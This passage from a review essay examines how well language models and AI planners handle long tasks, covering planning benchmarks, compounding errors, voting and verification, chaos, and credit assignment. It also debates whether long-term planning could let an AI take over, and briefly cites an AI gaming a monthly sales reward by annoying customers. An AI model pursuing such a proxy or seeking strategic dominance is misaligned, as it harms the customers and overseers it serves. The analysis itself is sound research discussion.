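Compute costs can vary widely between problems. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that the Navier–Stokes effort took $2.7 million of compute, compared with an average of $110 for nine other solved problems. Both figures are very uncertain, but the ratio is about 24,000. A single famous problem can't establish a trend, especially since OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that someone had already solved two problems of that rank. A failure in October also doesn't mean that a problem was out of reach. The October papers proved only a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and needed more than the standard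 procedure to do it, but Binder reports that on November 20 an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the hypothesis itself.

All these figures leave out training, during which the model learned which mathematical steps are promising. If learning this took an enormous amount of searching, the exponential search may have been done in advance, as Lunt's essay argued about Go. The same training serves thousands of problems, so the compute per problem can still be low, even with training included. But OpenAI hasn't published the training compute or the number of practice problems, so nobody outside the company can calculate that figure.

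Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, argues that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might only exploit the fact that computers can check mathematics. The October results don't show which is true, because every problem was mathematical. Most long projects have no comparable automatic checker, and even in mathematics checking costs money. Binder estimates that formalising a solution in Lean took $940 of compute on average, more than eight times as much as finding one.

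## Long plans and accumulating errors in language models

Planning benchmarks resemble long projects more than mathematical proofs do. The model reads the rules of a domain, a starting state and a goal, and writes a complete plan. A program checks the plan action by action, and a single illegal action makes it invalid. A model can fail because it never finds a route to the goal, or because it makes a mistake while writing out a route it has found.

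### From PlanBench to the level of classical planners

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a benchmark built from the kinds of problems that appear in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and found that even the leading language models of the time fell well short at generating plans. Progress was slow until OpenAI's o1. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1 did far better than earlier models but was still a long way from solving the whole benchmark. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) then paired o1 with external verifiers, which improved the results and guaranteed that any plan the combined system returned was correct.

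PlanBench's block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training. They checked every plan with the validation program VAL and counted any valid plan, however long. The models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each task.

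| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and conditions. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but a language model loses the hint that a truck can carry a package. Without the names, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, but this doesn't seem to explain its smaller drop, because it solved seven fewer tasks in the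 four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't.

The totals combine domains with very different results. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, plans repeat the same pattern many times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Sokoban, which has no simple strategy, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. On block-stacking tasks, Gemini often used the familiar method of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks, which takes hardly any search. The results are therefore better evidence that models can find and apply a good procedure than that they can search deeply when none exists.

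Several of the valid plans had over 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for a passenger lift. The models used far more computation than the classical planners, which typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core.

Smaller models have given much worse results. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash block-stacking problems described in ordinary language. With 30 blocks, neither model produced a valid plan more than 20% of the time. Corrêa and colleagues used larger models, formal problem descriptions, and a prompt with worked examples and a list of common pitfalls. It isn't clear which of these explains their better results.

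Gemini 3 Flash did far better when it only had to translate the problem into a formal description for a classical planner. Its translations were all correct, even with 100 blocks. But Jiang and colleagues' planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so they counted a perfect translation as a success. Translating the problem leaves the search to the planner and doesn't make it any easier.

### Two planning abilities

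A score for complete plans doesn't show what a model is bad at. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 1,040 questions about individual parts of planning, such as which actions are possible in a given state, what state an action leads to, whether a condition can ever become true, and which landmarks a problem has.

Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with a statistical method from educational testing, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to infer how many separate abilities a test measures. Two abilities fitted the data best. *Operational reasoning* covers single actions and their immediate effects, and *structural enumeration* covers reachability and landmarks. The best-fitting statistical model multiplies the chances of success on each ability, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.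 If a question needs both, and a language model has a 90% chance of success on the first and a 20% chance on the second, it answers correctly 18% of the time.

Operational reasoning improved with larger models and with written reasoning, but structural enumeration barely changed. Huang and colleagues also had models run an explicit search, using files to track states still to explore, states already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, the search was no more accurate overall than ordinary written reasoning.

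The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to leading models. The structural questions are also harder in one respect than planning itself. A model has to rule out every plan to show that a condition can't be reached, but it needs to find only one working plan to solve a planning task. A model could therefore be weak at structural enumeration and still plan well in domains with a dependable procedure, where its main difficulty would be carrying out the procedure without a mistake.

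### The argument from compounding errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n, which has the same form as the probability π in the bound for Levin tree search. At p = 0.999, the probability of success is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 3 × 10^−435 for a million steps.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made accumulating errors the best-known argument against language models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concludes that such models are "doomed" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive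 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same verdict from a talk in September 2025.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. Another critique, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), argues that the formula is a loose bound for transformers because they can look back over their own output.

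The assumption that every step has some minimum chance of error matters more than the assumption that errors are independent. The chance of a flawless run is always the product of the chances of getting each step right when all the earlier ones were right. If each of those chances is at most 0.999, the chance of completing n steps without error is at most 0.999^n, whether or not the errors are independent. To avoid this exponential decline, a model needs steps where the chance of error is close to zero, or some way of recovering from mistakes.

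Reasoning models do recover from errors. A commenter in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. The mathematics results of October 2026, which took up to an estimated 20 million tokens each, support this. If any single error ruined the result, a model would have to average no more than one error per 29 million tokens to have an even chance of getting through 20 million. The model much more likely made many mistakes and abandoned or repaired them.

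Miranda proposes an alternative model in which a system can go off track and get back on. Suppose it goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.2 at each step. As the task gets longer, its chance of being on track settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 0.004%. Miranda suggests testing which model better fits the success rates of real systems that work with a verifier. Recovery requires that mistakes can be undone, which is true of errors in a draft proof but not of a payment to the wrong account.

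Even where errors are fatal, a small gain in accuracy per step can allow much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* rearranges the formula to show that the longest task a model can complete with probability s is ln s / ln p steps. For an even chance of success, this is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long. By contrast, in an exhaustive search with 35 actions per step, ten times as much computation adds less than one step. Forecasters use the same formula in the half-life model of AI agents, which a later section examines.

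### Tower of Hanoi and the "collapse" of reasoning

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, using simulators to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. Near the point of failure, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

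Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the models to follow, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The algorithm should have helped if their main difficulty was finding the solution, so this result points to a problem with execution. Shojaee and colleagues take it as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning, while *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that the models had the plan but made mistakes in following it.

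A constant error rate doesn't fit the results, though, because it would put the first mistake at about the same move whatever the size of the puzzle. Claude's first mistake often came around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. In another puzzle, River Crossing, Claude went wrong after about four moves, even in a version with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare on the web, so the models may have had little practice with them.

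*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the design of the experiments. One objection is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. This invalidates the results for the largest River Crossing puzzles, but it doesn't explain the failure on the 11-move version, which has only three pairs.

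Lawsen also argues that models cut their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the full 12-disk solution. Most models failed before nine disks, so they hadn't reached the limit, but Lawsen quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Early stopping could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not a wrong move in the middle of a list.

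In the reply's most useful experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a program instead of a list of moves. They wrote a short function that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens and with very high accuracy. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the recursive solution is well known, so there is little reason to doubt the result. When a model writes a program, the chance of a mistake depends on the program's length, because the computer running it makes the moves without error.

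Language models can also write programs that solve planning problems other than famous puzzles. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write one Python program for each of 17 planning domains. The model first wrote its strategy in pseudocode, a structured outline of the program. It then used the outline to solve a few practice tasks, and the plan validator VAL checked the plans. When a plan failed, the model had to work out which part of the outline was responsible and correct it before writing the program. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test tasks. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task.

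*A model of errors in transformers* attributes mistakes on long, repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies in the network's attention mechanism, which selects the parts of the text that matter for the next token. The inaccuracies add up until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. The researchers derived a formula for accuracy with only two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. The formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. On this account, accuracy can fall sharply without a collapse of reasoning. The researchers were also able to reduce the error rate by changing the prompt.

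### Models misled by their own mistakes

The running-sum task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* involves no search. When the models had to look up the value of just one word per turn and add it to the total, almost all of them got the first turn right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which has 32 billion parameters, made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

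The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when the record was perfect, which shows that length itself does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

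Larger models handled long tasks much better, but earlier errors in the record still misled them. Prompting models to check their answers didn't fully solve this problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it. Models trained to reason before answering were not misled, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors could compound. If each error adds c to the chance of an error at every later step, the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate at the first step. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate reaches 0.27% by step 100 and 14% by step 500. The formula is meant as an intuition and has not been fitted to data.

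Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the model's first mistake. It matters for tasks that tolerate a few errors or allow the model to correct them. In Miranda's terms, it makes further errors more likely once the system is off track, so the system may take longer to recover.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could process no more than six.

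| Model, reasoning before it answers | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the p^n formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. All these models are from 2025. Majority voting among complete answers increased the length only slightly, which is surprising given how well voting worked in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run.

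### Why checking every step changes the growth

The difference is that Meyerson and colleagues held a vote on every move, so a mistake could be outvoted before the next move depended on it.

Their system accepts an answer once it leads every rival by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

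1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999, a lead of one vote gives a wrong decision about once in 1,000 steps, a lead of two about once in a million, and a lead of three about once in a billion. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the chance of a perfect run is practically zero with a lead of one, 35% with two and 99.9% with three.

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by roughly the same factor. The lead therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, and the total number of votes grows as n ln n, slightly faster than n. The table gives the average number of votes per step needed for a 95% chance of completing the whole task without an error.

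| Accuracy of one vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 210 | 295 |

From the first column to the last, the task becomes a million times longer, but the number of votes per step only about doubles. Even a model that is right 60% of the time could, in theory, complete a billion steps.

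The saving disappears if each vote covers many steps. A voter gets a whole block of m steps right with probability p^m, so the computation needed grows roughly as 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps takes about 23,000 times as much computation as voting on single steps. This helps explain why voting on complete answers helped so little with the running sums.

Splitting a task into small steps can also make each step more reliable, because the model has less to read and write at a time. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas a model that writes out the whole solution has to handle an ever longer text. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar benefit when a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, translated block-stacking problems with 100 blocks. It succeeded 30% of the time when it translated each problem in one go,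 and every time when it translated one sentence at a time.

The formula assumes that different votes on the same step go wrong independently. In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced the risk of votes going wrong together by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

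Voting can't correct a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, and requiring a larger lead makes that answer more likely to win. *Beyond Exponential Decay* draws on research that separates random slips, which vary from one sample to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which cause similar errors every time. Voting removes only the random slips, and one gap in knowledge can be enough to ruin a million-step task.

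A verifier can handle gaps in the model's knowledge better than voting can, since it can reject an answer that every sample agrees on. With a perfect verifier, the cost is proportional to the number of steps, n. If the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong step, the cost again grows exponentially with n, but more slowly because the error rate is much smaller. If the model is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 1% of its mistakes, about one accepted step in 900 is wrong. The task length at which the model has an even chance of success rises from about 7 steps to about 620.

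### When no check exists

The prompt contained the strategy, so every move in the million-step run had a single right answer. Checking only that each move was legal would not have been enough, because a move that undoes the previous one is also legal. In Sokoban, a legal push can make the level unsolvable, and finding out whether it has may take a long search. Checking whether each step is right changes the growth only if the check doesn't require searching through the step's consequences.

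Meyerson and colleagues ask whether some important problems can't be broken into small, reliable steps, or whether finding those steps would take an infeasible amount of computation. In early experiments, they had models propose ways to split a task in two and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication has well-known methods and a single right answer. In an open-ended project, sound proposals rarely match exactly, so the system needs another way to judge which ones are equivalent.

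Shojaee and colleagues similarly note that the precise step-by-step validation their simulators provide may not be feasible in less structured domains. The model can judge its own steps, but this is a weak substitute. Stein and colleagues used VAL because of evidence that self-judgment can worsen results on reasoning problems.

Most real projects mix steps that a system can check immediately with others that it can't. If a system can check and repair all but u steps, and gets each of those u steps right with probability p, its chance of success is about p^u, however many other steps the project has. A 1,000-step project with ten uncheckable steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, succeeds 35% of the time. If the number of uncheckable steps grows in proportion to the project's length, a project ten times as long has 100 of them, and its chance of success is 0.003%.

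## Limits that cheaper search does not remove

A planner with enough computing power to search to any depth would still be searching a model of the world, and a wrong model leads to wrong plans. It would have to learn that model from experience, and long projects provide little experience to learn from. Its plans would also affect other people, who might change their behaviour in response.

### How prediction errors grow

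In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, an initial error e reaches size E after T·log₂(E/e) days. Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by one doubling time, no matter how good the measurements already were.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a player trying to keep a ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, so it drifts further off course on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, which doubles it at least every 0.43 bounces. Once the error reaches about 2 cm, the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

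| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 4.3 bounces. A thousand times more computation extends an exhaustive search with five actions per step by the same number of steps. But precision has a limit, because measuring the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom makes its velocity less certain. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says that better measurement can remove some uncertainty and extend forecasts a little, but that other uncertainty will remain however intelligent the forecaster is.

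This limit applies to both people and AI, but good players can mostly avoid it. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. This mostly keeps the ball out of the part of the table where its motion is chaotic.

Frequent correction also helps. Suppose a player could catch the ball after every three bounces and aim it again to within 0.1 mm. The error would grow to about 1.3 cm before each correction brought it back to 0.1 mm. The player could keep the ball in play indefinitely with aim a million times less precise than the atomic limit. Without corrections, even atomic precision would keep it in play for only about 12 bounces.

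A planner may also be able to make a system less chaotic. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which can swing unpredictably but stays upright when vibrated fast enough. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter suggests that an AI asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Chaos rules out such plans only if every way of reaching the goal depends on something the planner can neither predict nor control.

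### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

Models can also be wrong because the planner has seen too little of the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a planner with such a model can do better by planning fewer steps ahead, even with unlimited computation. They controlled the horizon with the discount factor γ, treating 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps that matter. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps, and 0.99 to about 100.

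The reason is overfitting, in which a system treats chance patterns in its data as real. A planner that considers only the next reward always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens later can't affect its choice. With a longer horizon, the best policy depends on where each action leads. In a world with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could then be the best, depending on the details of the model. If the planner has little data, a poor policy may look best by chance.

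The paper's upper bound on the planner's loss has two parts. A longer horizon shrinks the part that comes from ignoring distant rewards but increases the part that comes from errors in the model. The model-error part grows with at least the square of the horizon and falls with the square root of the number of observations, so keeping it constant over a horizon ten times longer requires at least 10,000 times as much data. The amount of data needed grows steeply with the horizon, but polynomially rather than exponentially.

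Jiang and colleagues tested a planner on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states each. The planner learned about each world from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best planning horizon could be shorter than the one used to score the results, and it tended to lengthen as the planner got more data. Gathering data through experiments therefore extends how far ahead it is useful to plan, at least when the experiments are easy to run. A planner can also look further ahead in the parts of a problem that it models accurately.

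Planning less far ahead doesn't always reduce performance much. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of a problem's rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate.

This applies to people too. A manager who understands a market poorly should also avoid elaborate five-year plans. But an AI that can search deeply may be more exposed to the problem than a person, because it can find complicated plans that look good only due to errors in its model.

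### Does extra intelligence help with long-term plans?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that unpredictability limits the advantage an AI could gain from long-term planning. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and that an AI able to carry out long-term plans may be possible, but they claim such an AI wouldn't have a large advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

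Predicting events further ahead initially takes more skill and data. But beyond some point, many real systems become unpredictable, and a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule. A detailed simulation helps forecast next week's weather, but for a day next year the seasonal average is about as good. Intelligence should therefore help most at intermediate time horizons, so Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to have a much larger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

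As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

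This evidence is weaker than it looks because companies select leaders for many traits. If success depended equally on ten unrelated traits, the top 0.1% of people would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each. The scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest firms. Comparisons among people cover a narrow range of ability, so they may be weak evidence about a system far outside that range.

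One reply to the argument is that a slight advantage may be enough. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy, for example, can choose a better time to attack. Barak and Edelman would compare the AI with people who have good AI tools, so the AI would need an advantage even over them. But such tools may not keep people competitive. According to a footnote in their essay, teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero. Barak and Edelman attribute this to the human players having become superfluous. Business is far less predictable than chess, however, so the same may not happen there.

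Another reply, from Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is that prediction has limits but there is no reason to assume that humans are close to them. The best evidence for this comes from Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events. Its top participants, the "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away.

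If chaos had been the main obstacle, tripling the range would have required far greater precision. For example, if a forecast fails once its initial error has grown a hundredfold, tripling its range requires making the initial error 10,000 times smaller. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, and Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. So the other participants were probably limited by their judgment, which leaves room for improvement. But Sotala also cites Tetlock's finding that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. It isn't known how much of that decline a better forecaster could avoid.

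Sotala also expects AI to build larger explicit models than people can. People's mental simulations tend to include only about three causes and six changes of state. In one case, a professor used three economic variables to predict fairly accurately how Poland would change after adopting a market economy. The prediction was partly wrong because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. Because the model was explicit, the professor could add the government's caution as another variable. An AI with more working memory could track many such variables and correct them as evidence arrived.

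Plans can also change as events unfold. A company entering a foreign market can open one shop, see what happens, and decide whether to open more, instead of predicting its sales ten years ahead. Replanning turns one long prediction into a series of shorter ones, where Barak and Edelman say intelligence is most useful. Their argument therefore applies best to decisions that are hard to reverse and take years to show results. People can replan too, but an AI that monitors events continuously could do it more often.

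### Learning from long projects

A system that learns to plan needs to find out which of its decisions were good. Sotala describes research on why experience produces expertise in some professions but not in others. Weather forecasters face similar problems every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may face a different problem each time and never find out. Skilled intuition requires situations with reliable clues, long practice, and fast, clear feedback, and a learned value function or policy requires much the same.

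Feedback on long projects is usually slow and often ambiguous. If a product fails after two years, the cause could be its design, its price, a competitor or bad luck. Working out how much each decision contributed is called *credit assignment*. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) uses a common training method for language-model agents, in which an agent takes a series of actions and then receives a single reward, 1 for success or 0 for failure. That reward doesn't show which action was responsible.

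In a simple model, the experience needed to learn which decisions are good grows with the square of a project's length. Suppose a project involves H independent decisions, each of which adds or subtracts one point from the final score. To find out whether one decision was good, the learner compares projects that made it with projects that didn't. The other decisions add random variation, so it takes about 4H projects for the difference in average score to be twice as large as its typical error. Each project has H steps, so learning takes about 4H² steps in total, or 400 for a project with ten decisions and four million for one with 1,000.

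The growth can also be exponential. Barak and Edelman consider tasks where any step may lead to a dead end and only a completed task earns a reward. If each step has a 5% chance of failing, the agent completes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts. Until it succeeds, it has almost nothing to learn from. They point out that AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in the real world.

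An agent that starts with some skill gets much more feedback. If earlier training has cut the chance of failure to 0.5% per step, the agent completes 200 steps 37% of the time. Trainers can also start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them, or reward intermediate results. But an intermediate reward helps only if it predicts the final result. For example, an AI trained on monthly sales may raise sales this month by annoying customers, which can reduce later sales.

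Slow feedback also affects people. A chief executive might see only a dozen major strategies succeed or fail in a career. AI has an advantage because thousands of copies can work on separate projects and pool the results. But if each project takes a year to show results, every round of learning still takes a year. A simulator can speed this up, but only as far as its predictions are accurate.

Current AI also seems to need far more data than people do. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens a year, while a future AI will train on a trillion or so. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to take in as much (they print five million, apparently by mistake). If AI keeps learning this inefficiently from experience, a shortage of long projects will affect it more than it affects people.

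### Horizon length in forecasts of training compute

Ajeya Cotra accounted for slow feedback in an influential 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy, known as the biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI, partly from comparisons with the human brain. One input was the "effective horizon length", which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the AI better or worse. Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon is a different measure, of how much lookahead a task requires.

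In Cotra's calculation, training compute was roughly the number of training examples, multiplied by the length of each example (the horizon length) and by the compute needed to run the AI for one second. Compute therefore grows only in proportion to the horizon length, but a year has about 30 million seconds, so an AI that needs a year to learn from each example would take about 30 million times as much compute as one that needs a second. Cotra's median estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending largely on the horizon length. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole by hand, which gives feedback within a second, with running a company, where feedback can take years, and estimates that their horizon lengths differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

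In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton and colleagues used a toy problem to test the effect of horizon length. *Elastic Horizon* summarises the result by saying that horizon length changed the scaling law's coefficient but not its exponent. A longer task therefore multiplied the compute needed for a model of a given size by about the same factor for small and large models. This fits Cotra's decision to treat the horizon as a multiplier, although a toy problem can't show how large the multiplier would be for running a company.

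The estimate falls sharply if an AI can learn most of what it needs from short tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and use only a little data from long ones. For example, a billion one-second examples and 30 one-year examples take about the same total running time. If 30 long examples are enough to adapt the AI, adding them only doubles the total running time. If the AI needs a billion long examples, Cotra's largest estimates look more reasonable.

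Language models have since provided evidence that training on short tasks can prepare an AI for long ones. They get feedback at every token when learning to predict text, and after every answer in reinforcement learning. In 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported on 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Other agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. These results make it hard to believe that an AI must learn every long task from a huge number of equally long examples.

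But those projects were well specified, and software gives quick feedback on each component. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly limits its forecast about very long tasks to software that is easy and cheap to check and requires few new ideas. The evidence shows that training on short tasks can transfer to long projects made of checkable parts, but not yet that it can teach an AI to choose a good ten-year strategy.

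Cotra's headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). However, the forecast could have been too late even if its assumptions about horizon length were right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra underestimated annual growth in effective compute.

### Opponents and other agents

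A competitor, unlike a bridge, may change its behaviour because someone has predicted it. A company that plans to win customers by cutting prices has to consider that its rivals may cut theirs too. Data on how customers responded to earlier price cuts can be misleading if rivals didn't change their own prices at the time. Barak and Edelman list the large number of interacting people, each hard to predict, as one of the main reasons long-term strategies are unreliable.

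Unlimited search would solve this problem in chess, because the rules are fixed and the opponent's goal is the opposite of the program's. The program could work out the best response to every possible reply. In most other conflicts, a planner doesn't know all of its opponents' options, or what they want.

Opponents can also choose to be unpredictable. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option at random with equal probability will win, draw and lose equally often on average, however intelligent the other player is. Most contests leave more room for skill. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain but say the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success.

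Unlike bad weather, opponents look for weaknesses, as the program trained to beat KataGo did. AI may be more vulnerable to this than people, because an attacker with access to a copy can test it millions of times. Copies of a system also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. But developers can train an AI against the attacks they find and then update every copy.

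Long-term plans often also need other people's consent. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation and works only if the company follows it for years. They doubt that a sensible board would trust the AI blindly. This obstacle is greater for AI than for people while AI lacks a track record, but an AI could reduce it by making successful decisions on smaller matters. The obstacle also applies only to plans that people can't check. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so an AI may be able to justify a plan that no person would have discovered.

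Replanning lets a planner respond to what others do instead of predicting every reaction in advance. But experiments are less dependable when others can react, because a trial can reveal the plan. A shop that tests a new price in one town also shows it to competitors, who may respond before the full launch. Rivals may also behave differently once the stakes are higher, so a plan that succeeds in a trial may fail on a larger scale.

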